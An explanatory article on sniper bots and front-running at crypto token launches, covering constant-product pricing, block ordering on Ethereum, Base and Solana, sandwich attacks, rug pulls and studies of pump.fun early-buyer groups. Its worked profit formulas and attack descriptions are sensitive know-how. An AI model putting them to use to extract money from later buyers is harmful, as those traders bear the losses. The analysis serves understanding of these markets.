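# Sniper bots at token launches and what they imply for AI agents that trade on speed

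## How a token goes on sale on a blockchain

A sniper bot is a program that automatically buys a new crypto token as soon as anyone can trade it, so that its owner can sell at a higher price to people who buy a little later. Such bots have operated on the large public blockchains for years. Because every trade on these blockchains is public, researchers can study this contest for speed in unusual detail. Their findings bear on the newer question of what will happen in other markets when AI systems compete to trade first.

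Most trading bots are ordinary programs that follow rules a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if a new token appears, spend this much on it". An AI agent of the kind Algithami surveys in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) uses an AI model to choose the steps towards a goal, call outside tools and revise its plan as results come in, with little human direction.

### From a new token to an open pool

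A blockchain is a ledger of who owns what, with matching copies kept on many computers. Ethereum, one of the largest, also stores and runs small programs. A token on Ethereum is one of these programs, consisting mainly of a table of accounts and balances and the rules for changing them. To create a token, someone sends the network a transaction, which is a signed instruction that carries a fee and, in this case, contains the program. The token exists once the network executes the transaction. Often the whole supply then sits in the creator's account, or wallet.

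Whoever writes a token's program sets its trading rules, which can work against buyers. Dedaub's *Token Safety Report* (2026), a weekly scan by a blockchain security firm, found code giving the owner special privileges in 82% of the tokens it analysed for the last full week of November 2026, and a mechanism for taxing trades in half of them. In 50 tokens, a simulated purchase succeeded but the sale after it failed.

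Nobody can buy the token until someone offers it for sale. On a stock exchange, sellers would post prices and wait. On a blockchain, tokens are usually sold through a liquidity pool, a program that holds two assets and sells one for the other at a price set by a formula. The creator, or anyone else who owns both assets, deposits some of each and becomes the pool's liquidity provider, typically in return for a share of the trading fees. For example, the creator might deposit 10 ETH (Ethereum's own currency) and 1,000,000 tokens. The pool opens when the network executes that deposit, and the first buyer after that gets the starting price.

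The best-known formula is the constant-product rule. Write x for the amount of ETH in the pool and y for the number of tokens. Every trade must then leave the product of the two unchanged:

x × y = k

Suppose the pool starts with x = 10 ETH and y = 1,000,000 tokens. Their product k is 10,000,000, and the starting price x/y is 0.00001 ETH per token. The first buyer pays in 0.1 ETH, ignoring fees. The pool now holds 10.1 ETH, so to keep k constant it must hold 10,000,000 / 10.1 ≈ 990,099 tokens, and the buyer receives the other 9,901 or so. Her average price is about 1% above the starting price. The next small purchase will be priced at 10.1 / 990,099 ETH per token, about 2% above the starting price.

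A second buyer who also pays 0.1 ETH gets about 9,707 tokens, roughly 2% fewer than the first buyer, only because they bought later. Bigger purchases widen the gap because the price after a trade is x²/k, which grows with the square of the ETH in the pool. A purchase of 1 ETH raises x by 10% and the price by 21%.

### Blocks, and what traders can see before a trade happens

A blockchain gathers transactions into blocks and executes each block's transactions in a fixed order, rather than executing each one as it arrives. Each transaction starts from the balances left by the previous one, so two purchases from the same pool in the same block get different prices. The block producer decides which transactions enter the next block and in what order. Traders can offer the block producer an extra payment, called a priority fee, to have their transactions executed earlier.

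Ethereum can add a new block every twelve seconds. According to *Block proposal*, a page of the Ethereum project's documentation, blocks are produced by validators, who have each deposited at least 32 ETH and get a turn only occasionally. In practice, a validator often leaves assembling the block to a specialist called a builder. A transaction normally waits in the mempool, the set of submitted transactions that are not yet in a block, which anyone can read on Ethereum. The creator's instruction to open a pool and the first purchases may therefore be publicly visible for several seconds before the pool exists. Traders can avoid this exposure by sending a transaction privately to a builder.

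Because of the wait, a buyer also does not know exactly what price she will get, so she usually states the smallest number of tokens she will accept. If earlier trades have pushed the price past that limit, her transaction reverts, meaning the purchase does not happen. The failed transaction still takes up space in the block, and she still pays a fee.

Algithami assumes that pending transactions are publicly visible on blockchains in general, and warns that AI agents should regard mempools as hostile territory. That fits Ethereum but fits newer chains less well.

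Base, for example, is a layer-2 chain started by the crypto exchange Coinbase. It executes transactions itself and then posts the data to Ethereum, where others can check it. Base currently has a single active sequencer, the machine that produces its blocks. Since 5 November 2026, the sequencer has produced a complete block every 200 milliseconds, according to Base's *200ms blocks*. Before that, a complete block took two seconds, although Base already published each one in instalments. According to Base's *Block Building*, the sequencer starts each block by taking a snapshot of the waiting transactions and sorting them by priority fee. A transaction that arrives after the snapshot waits for the next block, however much it pays.

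Unlike Ethereum, Base has no public mempool, because its nodes do not share pending transactions with each other. Some parties can still see pending orders, however. The wallet company or server through which a trader submits an order receives it before the sequencer does, and Base notes that some of these intermediaries share or sell this information. Some nodes also list the pending transactions they hold to anyone with access, and the sequencer receives every transaction in plain text.

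Solana, the chain on which pump.fun (the launch site discussed below) operates, takes a third approach. Its block producers, called leaders, take turns of four consecutive slots. The network cut slot length from 400 to 200 milliseconds in four steps, the last on 9 October 2026, according to the Solana Foundation's *Reduced Slot Times* (2026). A leader's turn therefore lasts about 0.8 seconds. Solana has no shared mempool like Ethereum's, and transactions go straight to the current leader or ahead to the next one. The leader and whoever relays the transactions can see them, but ordinary traders cannot. The Solana Foundation considers shorter slots fairer because each leader has less time alone in control.

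On Ethereum, a trader can often learn of a new pool before it opens and has seconds to prepare. On Base and Solana, most traders learn of a token only when a block containing it comes out, and the next block follows a fifth of a second later. Most people need longer than that to press a button when a light comes on. Latency, the delay between an event and a trader's order taking effect, therefore matters most, and a person clicking a mouse cannot realistically compete.

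### Tokens that start on a bonding curve

An ordinary pool needs somebody to put up the 10 ETH. Launchpads, websites that let users create a token by filling in a form, can avoid this requirement. Pump.fun, the dominant launchpad on Solana, advertises "no liquidity to seed, no presales, no team allocations". Its tokens go on sale as soon as they are created, initially priced by a bonding curve, a formula under which each purchase raises the price.

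Gafarov (2026) explains in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* that pump.fun prices tokens with the same constant-product formula, but uses virtual reserves. "Virtual" means that the program calculates prices as if it held a starting sum that nobody has deposited. If the 10 ETH in the earlier example (whose numbers are not pump.fun's own) were only a figure in the program, the first buyer would still pay 0.1 ETH, receive 9,901 tokens and move the price by 2%, as in the pool. But the only real money in the program would then be the 0.1 ETH she paid.

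Holders can sell back to the curve at any time without having to find a buyer. The curve can pay them only from the real money it holds, all of which came from buyers. If one trader takes out more than she put in, others must end up with less than they put in. Fees also leave the system, so traders on the curve as a group take out less than they paid. Gafarov therefore describes early profit on a launchpad as a transfer from later buyers to earlier ones, whereas a liquidity provider's return would be payment for supplying liquidity. Any gain a sniper makes also comes from later buyers.

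This part of the argument is mostly accounting, and it holds whether or not anyone behaves badly. It doesn't show which buyers lose or whether they mind, since some may be gambling knowingly.

Pump.fun promises visitors equal access to buy and sell from the start, but a token's creator can make an initial purchase as part of the launch. Gafarov found that some creators buy enough to bring the curve to 20 SOL at once (SOL is Solana's currency). In those launches, everyone else, including bots, starts from a price the creator has already raised.

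If a curve takes in a fixed amount of SOL, the token "graduates" from the curve, and the money moves into an ordinary liquidity pool on pump.fun's exchange, PumpSwap. Until the summer of 2026, roughly a fifth of that money stayed locked in the pool permanently. The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026) describes a feature named BOOST, which instead spends that portion on a series of automatic purchases of the token over the first five minutes after graduation, and then destroys the tokens it bought. Anyone still holding the token at graduation can therefore count on a burst of demand at a known time.

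### How many tokens launch, and how few trade much

Making a token costs so little that people make them in huge numbers. Dedaub counted 161,427 tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. Of these, 104,760 were on BNB Smart Chain (a network with ties to the exchange Binance), 31,582 on Base, 22,586 on Robinhood Chain and only 2,499 on Ethereum. Dedaub does not cover Solana, where Gafarov recorded 200,443 pump.fun launches in 88.3 hours at the end of September, or about 38 a minute.

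Very few of these tokens have enough money behind them to trade in any useful sense. Dedaub's scan found 50 unsellable tokens, which made up 1.8% of those it classed as liquid. This implies that only about 2,700 tokens, under 2% of the week's total, were liquid.

Graduation rates on pump.fun vary too much for any single figure to be a reliable measure of success. The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months* (2026) reports a seven-day average of 0.26% in early June 2026, down 80% in three months. On 24 July, just after BOOST was introduced, the daily rate was 6.7%. BOOST takes effect only after a token graduates, so it cannot raise the rate directly. The Block attributes the jump to traders bidding more aggressively for tokens near the threshold because they expect the automatic purchases that follow graduation. The timing fits that explanation, but a few days of data cannot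 rule out a temporary novelty effect.

The graduation rate is also easy to get wrong. In *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, Kamat (2026) explains that she withdrew a very low figure, which exchange blogs and news sites had repeated in many languages, because her software followed most tokens closely only for their first few minutes. It could therefore record a token that graduated later as one that had not. Gafarov's data include 5,862 graduations, but dividing that number by the number of launches does not give a true rate either, because some of those tokens may have launched before the recording began, and some tokens that launched during it may have graduated after it ended.

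The most money a curve ever held is a steadier measure of a launch's success. Among the 154,045 launches for which Gafarov had complete records, 53% never held more than 1 SOL, 7.7% reached 20 SOL, and 2.4% reached 60. These shares overstate how well the typical launch did, because the incomplete records mostly belong to tokens for which the collector saw no purchases. If none of the tokens with incomplete records reached 20 SOL, the 7.7% falls to about 6%. Some of the tokens that reached 20 SOL did so with the creator's own money.

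For an early buyer, later demand matters as much as speed. She can profit only if other people buy after her, and in more than half of launches hardly anybody does. Even a bot that bought every new token within a fifth of a second would, most of the time, have almost no later buyers.

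## What sniping is and how it differs from front-running

Sniping a token means buying it the moment trading opens, in the hope of selling it for more to later buyers. People often use "sniping" and "front-running" as if they meant the same thing.

Front-running means knowing about another person's order and trading ahead of it. Sniping doesn't require knowing about anyone's order, though some bots both snipe and front-run.

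### What the bots do

Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues read the code of these bots for *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022). They found some bots free on GitHub and others for sale. The bots watch for a new pool and buy from it, and their owners then try to sell to later buyers.

Sniper bots differ mostly in how they detect a launch. The faster ones read the mempool for a pending transaction that will put the first money into a new pool. They send a purchase with a fee high enough to place it right after that transaction in the same block. This requires running a node, a computer with its own copy of the blockchain, which most users can't do. Many bots therefore wait until a website that lists blockchain activity, such as Etherscan, shows the new token. They buy later, at a price already changed by the faster bots' trades.

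Most of the bots only buy, and a person has to do the selling. Some variants sell automatically once the price has risen by a set percentage.

The code doesn't show how many people run such bots. To find bots in use, the researchers looked at pools on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) whose creators had withdrawn nearly all the money within a day, a common fraud known as a rug pull. They reasoned that an account that traded in many of these pools, seconds after each opened, must belong to a program that buys indiscriminately. On BSC they flagged 130 accounts that had traded in at least 100 such pools with an average delay under five blocks, which was 15 seconds at the time. On Ethereum, with thresholds of ten pools and three blocks, they flagged 64. Of the flagged accounts' trades, 31% on BSC and 60% on Ethereum were in the same block that opened the pool.

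Cernera and colleagues treat a same-block purchase as confirmation that the bot had read the mempool. But a creator trading in their own pools from a second account could produce the same pattern. The researchers treated every account as a separate person, and the busiest creator in their data made 17,936 tokens. Their counts are decent evidence that fast, repeated buying was common, but weaker evidence that outsiders did it.

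*Ready, Aim, Snipe!* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the same team, reports 1,395,042 sniping operations on BSC, with purchases totaling about $18.7 million, and 14,029 on Ethereum, with purchases totaling about $10.1 million. The average purchase was roughly $13 on BSC and $720 on Ethereum.

The 2022 study compares token snipers with two older kinds of bot: programs that place last-second bids on eBay, and "scalping" programs that buy scarce graphics cards from online shops for resale. Token snipers are more like scalping bots, which also try to buy first and sell to slower buyers. But unlike a shop, a constant-product pool never runs out of stock, because it raises the price as people buy.

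### Where a sniper's profit comes from

This example uses the same pool as the earlier one, which opens with 10 ETH and 1,000,000 tokens, and ignores fees. A sniper spends 2 ETH, late buyers spend a total of 8 ETH, the sniper sells, and then the late buyers sell.

| Step | ETH in pool afterwards | Tokens in pool afterwards | What changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool opens | 10 | 1,000,000 | |
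| Sniper buys | 12 | 833,333 | Sniper pays 2 ETH for 166,667 tokens |
| Late buyers buy | 20 | 500,000 | Late buyers pay 8 ETH for 333,333 tokens |
| Sniper sells | 15 | 666,667 | Sniper receives 5 ETH |
| Late buyers sell | 10 | 1,000,000 | Late buyers receive 5 ETH |

The product of the two reserves stays at 10,000,000. The sniper's purchase raises the price by 44% before the late buyers arrive. Without the sniper, the late buyers' 8 ETH would have bought 444,444 tokens, a third more than they got.

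The sniper paid 2 ETH and received 5, a profit of 3 ETH. The late buyers paid 8 ETH and received 5, a loss of 3 ETH. The pool ends as it began, so whoever funded it broke even, and the sniper's profit came from the late buyers.

The sniper profits by buying before the others and also selling before them. If the late buyers sell first, they return 333,333 tokens to a pool holding 20 ETH and get all 8 ETH back. The sniper then sells into a pool of 12 ETH and gets back the original 2, so nobody gains anything.

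By the same arithmetic, if no late buyers come, the sniper sells its 166,667 tokens back to a pool of 12 ETH and receives exactly the 2 ETH it spent. In practice, fees make this a small loss. *A Sea of Coins* (Naviglio, Tarantelli and Lillo, 2025) gives a trading fee of 0.3% for the exchange Uniswap V2. At that rate, buying and selling again would cost about 0.01 ETH, plus the fees for two transactions.

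There is a general formula for the cases in between. If the pool opens with x ETH, the sniper spends s, and later purchases bring the pool up to X, then the sniper's sale brings in

s × X² / (x × (x + s) + s × X)

With x = 10 and s = 2, the sniper makes a profit of 0.32 ETH if late demand is 1 ETH, 1.37 ETH if it is 4 ETH, and 3 ETH if it is 8 ETH. A sniper therefore has a direct interest in how many people buy the token afterwards.

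Quoted prices make these profits look bigger than they are. Just before the sniper sells, the price is 0.00004 ETH per token, so the sniper's holding seems to be worth 6.67 ETH. It fetches only 5 ETH because the sale pushes the price down. The late buyers are then left with tokens worth 7.5 ETH at the new quoted price, but the pool will pay them only 5 ETH for all of them.

These calculations also apply to pump.fun's launch curve, which uses the same formula. *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (2026) describes the exchange that tokens move to after graduation as using it too. If the opening 10 ETH were only a virtual reserve, the 10 ETH paid in by the sniper and the late buyers would be the only real money in the curve. The sniper would have put in a fifth of it and taken out half. Gafarov points out that anyone can compute exactly how their own trade will affect such a curve.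 A sniper still can't compute how much other people will spend afterwards.

Without the bot, the ordinary buyers who together spent the 8 ETH would have broken even as a group before fees. One of them would still have been first to get the cheap tokens and could have sold them early at the others' expense, but that gain would have stayed within the group.

The example also assumes that everyone eventually sells. Suppose instead that the token is worth 0.00004 ETH and keeps that value. Then the late buyers' tokens are worth 13.3 ETH, well above the 8 ETH they paid, and the sniper's are worth 6.7 ETH. The creator loses, because the pool sold half the supply for 10 ETH when it was worth 20. The sniper in that case resembles someone who buys underpriced concert tickets. This is a coherent defence of sniping, but it applies only to tokens that hold their value, and most pump.fun launches never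 attract much money.

### Trading ahead of an order already seen

Front-running is much older than blockchains. A trader on an exchange floor who overheard a broker discussing a client's large purchase could buy first and profit when that purchase raised the price. Eskandari, Moosavi and Clark (2019), in *SoK*, a survey of front-running on Ethereum, distinguish it from similar practices by what the trader reacts to. A front-runner sees a specific pending trade and acts before it goes through. An insider trader uses more general privileged information, without reacting to a particular order. An arbitrageur reacts fastest once a trade has gone through or the information is public.

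Eskandari and colleagues define front-running as profiting from "privileged" information. This definition fits a public mempool a little awkwardly, because they also count people who profit from reading pending orders on Ethereum, which everybody can see. There, the front-runner mainly exploits the delay between when an order is sent and when it is executed. The paper describes three forms of the attack: displacement, insertion and suppression.

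In displacement, the attacker takes the victim's place and doesn't care what happens to the victim's transaction. *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Ferreira Torres, Camino and State, 2021) gives the example of a program that pays a prize for solving a puzzle. An attacker sees the solution in a pending transaction, copies it, pays a higher fee and collects the prize. The paper also recounts a real case in which researchers tried to recover tokens through a function anyone could call. They suspected that bots were watching and tried to disguise the attempt, but a bot took the tokens first.

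A June 2017 token sale by the company Status.im comes closer to sniping. The number of tokens was limited, and the sale capped how much each deposit could buy. Eskandari and colleagues found that F2Pool, a group that then had about 23% of Ethereum's block-producing power, had moved money into 30 new accounts beforehand. When the sale opened, F2Pool put 31 purchases from those accounts into its own blocks, apparently without ever showing them to the rest of the network. Many other people's purchases failed. The researchers call this bulk displacement, although they grant that F2Pool didn't reorder transactions within a block. F2Pool could see other people's waiting orders and filled its own first, which fits the definition of front-running well enough. It was also buying a new token very early, so a block producer can front-run and snipe at the same time.

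In suppression, the attacker tries to keep other transactions out of the blocks. Fomo3D was a game on Ethereum in which the last person to buy a ticket before a timer ran out won the pot, and each purchase added 30 seconds. In August 2018, with about three minutes left, one player bought a ticket and then flooded the network with unrelated high-fee transactions. Nobody else's purchase got through, and the player won 10,469 ETH, then worth about $2.1 million. A sniper's profit, by contrast, depends on other people's purchases succeeding.

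Insertion also needs the victim's transaction to succeed. The attacker places one transaction before it and another after it, so traders call this a sandwich attack.

Ferreira Torres and colleagues searched more than 11 million Ethereum blocks for the three forms of front-running and found 199,725 attacks, with a total profit of $18.41 million. They could detect displacement only when the attacker had used a specialised program on the blockchain. Otherwise, an attacker looks like an honest user who happened to send a similar transaction first.

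### Sandwich attacks and snipes use the same arithmetic

The table above can also describe a sandwich attack. Suppose someone's order to spend 8 ETH is waiting in the mempool. An attacker buys with 2 ETH just before the order executes, then sells for 5 ETH immediately after it pushes up the price. The trades, the profit and the victim's 3 ETH loss are the same as in the sniper's case.

The attacker, however, has already seen demand for the token, while a sniper can only hope it will come. If all three transactions land in the right order in one block, the attacker has almost no risk of being left with worthless tokens.

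The victim of a sandwich can also protect herself by setting a minimum number of tokens for her purchase, a defence that works badly against snipers. Suppose the person spending 8 ETH expects 444,444 tokens and will accept up to 5% fewer. An attacker who spent 2 ETH first would leave her only 333,333, so her purchase would revert and the attack would fail. To stay within her limit, the attacker can spend only about 0.33 ETH, which cuts the profit from 3 ETH to about 0.7. A late buyer who arrives after a snipe sees a price that is already 44% higher and sets her limit from there, so her order goes through without triggering the limit.

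Both strategies are most profitable in small pools. Naviglio and colleagues, who collected data on 17,194 new Uniswap V2 tokens from October to December 2024, found that sandwich attacks were common among these tokens and more profitable in smaller pools. Under the formula above, the same purchases of 2 and 8 ETH would earn the attacker only about 0.03 ETH if the pool opened with 1,000 ETH instead of 10. A newly opened pool is often small, so it can attract snipers at the opening and sandwich attackers soon afterwards.

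Naviglio and colleagues also simulated a trader who bought each token at its 60th trade and sold once the price had risen enough. On tokens that buyers could resell, the simulated profit was about 47% of the money invested. But some of the profitable sales fell between a sandwich attacker's first purchase and the victim's order. An outsider could hardly have traded at those prices, even though they appear in the trading record, because all the transactions were in one block and most attackers had sent theirs privately.

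### Arbitrage and outdated quotes

Front-running refers to a position in the queue as well as a kind of knowledge. *SoK*, another survey (Mancino and Sevim, 2026), describes most ordering strategies in terms of two moves, front-running, which places a transaction ahead of another, and back-running, which places it immediately behind. A sandwich attack uses both. Arbitrage, which exploits a price difference between two markets, usually needs only back-running, because the arbitrageur waits for someone's trade to move the price in one market and then trades on the difference.

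A same-block snipe is also a back-run in terms of its position, because it comes right after the transaction that funds the pool. In its online library, the Bonding Curve Research Group uses a bot that buys new Uniswap listings as an example of back-running. The creator's deposit goes through as it would have without the snipe.

An arbitrageur can usually see both prices and can often buy and sell at once, whereas a sniper sees one price and has to guess a later one. Materwala, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximal Extractable Value in Decentralized Finance*, distinguish "value-creating" transactions, such as arbitrage that brings prices in different markets into line, from "value-diverting" ones, which move value from a victim to the trader. A sniper could claim to create value if the starting price was too low and the purchase corrected it. That claim is weak for the bots that Cernera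 and colleagues identified. They bought from huge numbers of pools within seconds, including ones whose creators were about to empty them, so their purchases can't have carried much information about what any token was worth. The claim is stronger for someone who studies tokens first and buys only a few.

Sometimes a single trade fits both descriptions. *Demystifying DeFi MEV Activities in Flashbots Bundle* (2023) records one trader supplying ETH and a token named MARSH to a pool, and another then buying MARSH from it. The second trader paid ETH worth $738,060 for tokens worth about $3.5 million at that day's listed price. The paper classes this as arbitrage, in a category where a change in a pool's liquidity moves its price out of line with other pools, but the buyer's timing is the same as a sniper's. The apparent gain of $2.8 million is based on the quoted price, and selling that many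 tokens might well have brought in far less.

On stock exchanges, "sniping" usually means trading at a price that public news has just made outdated. For example, a trading firm offers to sell shares at a stated price, news makes them worth more, and the fastest trader buys them before the firm can withdraw the offer. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame such races on exchanges that handle orders one at a time. Both kinds of sniper react quickly to public information, but the stock-market sniper takes money from the firm that posted the outdated price, while the token sniper takes it from later buyers.

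### Hard cases

A bot that buys immediately after a pool opens is sniping but not front-running, even if it saw the pending transaction that would open the pool. It can't trade ahead of the creator's transaction because the pool isn't available for trading until that transaction goes through.

Suppose the bot also sees someone's purchase queued behind the transaction that opens trading, and pays a higher fee to get in between. It is then front-running as well as sniping, because it is trading ahead of an order it knows about. If it sells right after that purchase, it has carried out a sandwich attack. A bot that paid the same fee without checking for waiting orders would take the same place in the queue and cost the buyer just as much, but it wouldn't be front-running, because it didn't know about the order it overtook.

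A creator who buys in the same transaction that creates the token, as pump.fun allows, isn't front-running either, because nobody else can have an order waiting for a token that doesn't exist yet. Even calling this sniping is a stretch, since nobody else could have bought first. Some creators get a similar advantage less openly. In *Exit Liquidity Machines*, pineanalytics traced purchases in a token's opening block to wallets linked to its creator. To an outsider, such purchases look like ordinary snipes.

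A friend who learns the launch time from the creator has private information about a coming event, not about another buyer's order. By Eskandari and colleagues' test, trading on it is closer to insider trading than to front-running, though its legal status is a separate question. It would be front-running if the creator also shared orders that other people had already placed and the friend bought ahead of them.

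The trading record often doesn't show which of these things happened, because it preserves who bought first much better than what they knew. Gafarov's data include each transaction's position in its block but not the order in which traders sent them, and Gafarov declines to call any group of wallets manipulative because the blockchain doesn't record intent. Eskandari and colleagues had no authoritative record of which orders were pending at the time of the Status.im sale, so they had to infer that F2Pool had kept its purchases private.

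The label makes little difference to how much the late buyers lose. They get the same 333,333 tokens from the same pool whether an outsider's bot, the creator or the creator's friend spends the first 2 ETH. If that first buyer then sells before the late buyers do, they lose the same 3 ETH.

Even if someone buys as quickly as a sniper and never sells, late buyers get a quarter fewer tokens than they would have without that purchase (333,333 instead of 444,444).

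But as long as the fast buyer doesn't sell, the late buyers can sell all their tokens back and recover their full 8 ETH. They get fewer tokens because of the early purchase, but they lose money only if the fast buyer sells before they do. They can't know in advance whether that will happen.

Front-running can even leave the trader being front-run better off. Mancino and Sevim describe traders who see a large pending purchase, add money to the pool just before it, collect the trading fees and withdraw right after. If such a trader doubled the example pool to 20 ETH and 2,000,000 tokens, a buyer spending 8 ETH would get 571,429 tokens instead of 444,444. The pool's other providers would lose fees they would otherwise have earned.

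The difference between sniping and front-running matters when choosing a defence. A front-runner needs to see someone's order before it goes through, so a buyer can protect herself by setting a tight price limit or sending the order privately. Neither step helps her against a sniper who bought before she decided to buy.

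## Who gains and who loses at launches

In the earlier example, the sniper made 3 ETH because late buyers turned up and it sold before they did. At real launches, either condition can fail. Studies that trace the money show that many bots buy into frauds run by the tokens' creators. On pump.fun, the groups of early buyers that researchers can identify receive less than half of what late buyers lose.

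### Bots as victims of exit scams

In their 2022 study, Cernera and colleagues found suspected snipers by looking at rug pulls, which they also call exit scams. The creator of such a pool can take buyers' money by withdrawing the pool's funds, without selling any tokens. In June 2021, for example, someone created a token named OnlyFans on BSC and opened a pool with 20 BNB (BSC's own currency), then worth about $7,180. The first purchase came six seconds later, and eleven other accounts followed. Two hours after creating the token, the creator withdrew everything in the pool, including the 2.67 BNB ($958) that the twelve accounts had paid in. The buyers still had their tokens but no pool to sell them in.

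*Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and Sniper Bots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2023), the revised version of that study, estimates that rug pulls within a day of launch had earned creators about $240 million by March 2022. On BSC, 39% of the attempts made a profit, compared with 62% on Ethereum. But an attempt on BSC cost about $10 on average, so one success could pay for many failures.

Suspected sniper bots traded regularly in rug-pull pools. On BSC, 130 suspected accounts made about 24% of all trades in these pools. On Ethereum, 64 accounts made only 3.5% of the trades, spread over 30% of the pools.

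Both versions of the study report that the bots traded in 235,777 BSC pools, but they give different shares of the total. The 2022 version gives 86.5%, although its total of 266,340 pools would make the share 88.5%. The 2023 version gives 68.7%, although its total of 272,349 would make it 86.6%. The true share is therefore probably a little under nine-tenths, and the 68.7% looks like a misprint. The 2023 version also says the bots made 24% of all 2,903,022 trades, but its count of 2,691,173 bot trades is far too high for that. The 2022 version's count of 646,339 fits much better.

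Cernera and colleagues suspect that such effortless frauds are profitable partly because bots buy from every new pool. That is plausible, but they counted the bots' trades, not their losses. The average trade in these pools was worth only about $3 on BSC, so the bots' quarter of the trades may not add up to much money.

Looking for bots in pools that turned out to be frauds also creates a selection problem, because the bots found there will have made bad purchases but may have earned the money back elsewhere. *Ready, Aim, Snipe!*, a broader study of sniping by Cernera and colleagues, reports that it succeeded more often on Ethereum than on BSC. A success rate doesn't show whether the bots made money overall, since a few large gains could outweigh many small losses, or a few large losses could outweigh many small gains.

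Some creators seem to have designed tokens to catch bots. In the blog post *Unraveling a Token Sniper Bait Operation*, mteam88 (2023) describes an operator on Ethereum who launched one token after another and had newly funded wallets trade each one back and forth to attract bots that check for activity before buying. Once outsiders bought the token, the operator withdrew the pool's money, often about 2 ETH more than before, and started again. mteam88 considered writing a bot to exploit the operator, but decided that it was too risky and that fees would use up the profit. This is one person's reading of one operation, so it doesn't show how common baiting was.

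### What late buyers lose on pump.fun

Pump.fun's design prevents this fraud while a token is on its bonding curve, because the creator has no deposit to withdraw. The creator can get the buyers' money only by selling tokens, like any other holder.

Gafarov looked for groups of wallets that repeatedly act together, for instance by buying the same new tokens at nearly the same time or by getting money from the same source. A wallet counted as a member only if its group was known before the token existed. Otherwise, a token's later success could have influenced which wallets looked like a group.

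Of the tokens launched during those 88.3 hours, 51,912 had at least two members and at least two other buyers in the first minute. Members first bought about 11 seconds after creation on average, and the other early buyers about 15 seconds after. Eleven seconds is slow for a sniper bot, so the figures below describe organised early buyers, only some of whom are snipers.

| Average result per token, in SOL | Group members | Matched early buyers | Late buyers |
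|---|---|---|---|
| Sales minus purchases | +0.21 | +0.04 | −2.34 |
| Profit on the tokens they sold | +1.00 | +0.62 | +0.18 |
| Sales minus purchases, plus an estimate for unsold tokens | +0.23 | +0.07 | −2.16 |

Each figure is the total across everyone in the column for a single token, averaged over all tokens. Late buyers are those who bought after the first minute.

The first row counts unsold tokens as worthless, and the second leaves them out. Late buyers as a group made a little money on the tokens they sold, presumably because some of them sold to people who came later still. Their losses are in the tokens they never sold. The third row values those tokens as if each wallet were the only one selling. This overstates their value, because a rush to sell would push the price down. Even then, late buyers are down 2.16 SOL.

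The members' 0.21 SOL is only about 9% of the 2.34 SOL that late buyers paid in and didn't get back. Gafarov concludes that most of the late buyers' losses go to other early buyers, the creator and fees. Part of the 2.34 SOL may also still be in the curve, which pays out only when holders sell their tokens back.

### What the matched comparison can show

Buying early explains part of the members' advantage. Gafarov first compared the members with an equal number of other early buyers of the same token and found a gap of 0.28 SOL per token. When the comparison wallets had also bought at a similar time and for a similar amount, the gap fell to 0.17 SOL.

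Both sets of wallets traded the same token, so the profit gap can't come from members picking better tokens. It could still come from other differences, such as members timing their sales better or having private knowledge of the creator's plans. An ordinary trader who joined a group therefore wouldn't necessarily earn an extra 0.17 SOL per token.

The −2.34 also doesn't measure how much the groups cost late buyers, who might have lost just as much in the same tokens without them. A test of whether members change what happens to a token would ideally compare tokens that were alike until the members arrived. Gafarov tried this by giving more weight to tokens without members that resembled the tokens with members in their first minute. After that minute, the price at least doubled in 8.8% of the tokens with members and 2.8% of the weighted comparison tokens.

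That apparently large effect is hard to interpret because many of the tokens with members were busier in their first minute than almost any token without members, so they had no close match. When Gafarov kept only the 18,521 tokens with close matches, the shares were 2.7% and 2.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members may push prices up, or they may go where trading is already busy.

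### What a second of delay costs

Gafarov also simulated a simple trading rule that bought a token if its curve reached 10 SOL within two minutes of launch and sold it within a minute. Out of 15,000 randomly chosen tokens, about 2,000 met the condition. Before costs, the rule earned an average of 5.4% per trade. Fees reduced this to 3.7%, and allowing for slightly worse prices than expected reduced it to 0.6%. Adding one second of delay turned it into a loss of 9.9%.

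Delay beyond the first second added much less to the average loss, which was 11.7% at five seconds. Under this rule, a person who takes five seconds to react does only slightly worse than a program that takes one.

The 0.6% is too close to zero to show that a trader with no delay would have made money. Even without costs, the median trade lost 22%, and a minority of big winners produced the positive average. The simulation also worked in whole seconds and didn't model how other traders would react, so it provides little evidence about the difference between a tenth and a fifth of a second, where the fastest bots compete.

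Copying the fast groups didn't work either. Gafarov simulated a follower who bought a token as soon as a known group showed up in it, using four choices of which groups to follow, four delays and two assumptions about costs. In all 32 combinations, the follower lost an average of between 4% and 11% per trade. Buying tokens at random did about as badly. By the time anyone can see that a group is buying, its purchases have already raised the price.

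*Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for followers. In copy trading, a program automatically repeats another wallet's trades, a service some tracking websites offer at one click. The researchers used a large language model to build a system that chooses which tokens and wallets to copy and when, and tested it on past trades in 6,000 tokens. The wallets it picked earned an average of 14% per token, while someone copying them would have earned an estimated 3%.

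The two results don't strictly conflict, since one system picks its wallets carefully and the other follows groups by a fixed rule. But small profits in tests on past data are fragile in this market. In one of Gafarov's tests, the same signals turned 1 SOL into 1.20 when the simulation dropped trades for which it could find no later price to sell at, but into 0.50 once the simulated curve included the money the trader had just paid into it.

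### A team of 126 wallets

Most of the groups are small, but Gafarov also found a few large pools of wallets that behave much more like snipers. One pool has 126 wallets and took part in about 95 launches an hour, around 5% of the total. Its first wallet typically bought two seconds after a token was created, and its third after four seconds.

Over the 88.3 hours, the team took out 1,629 SOL more than it put in, an average of only 0.19 SOL per token. It came out ahead on just 44% of its tokens, but it made money overall because it took part in thousands of launches and its average gain was larger than its average loss.

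The gains were also very uneven within the team. Ten wallets accounted for 77% of the gains among the team's wallets that came out ahead. One person may control many wallets, so it's hard to tell how the gains were divided among people. The team's wallets sent about 2,664 SOL to outside addresses, and five of those addresses received 63% of it. That would be consistent with a small number of owners, but Gafarov doesn't claim to know who they are.

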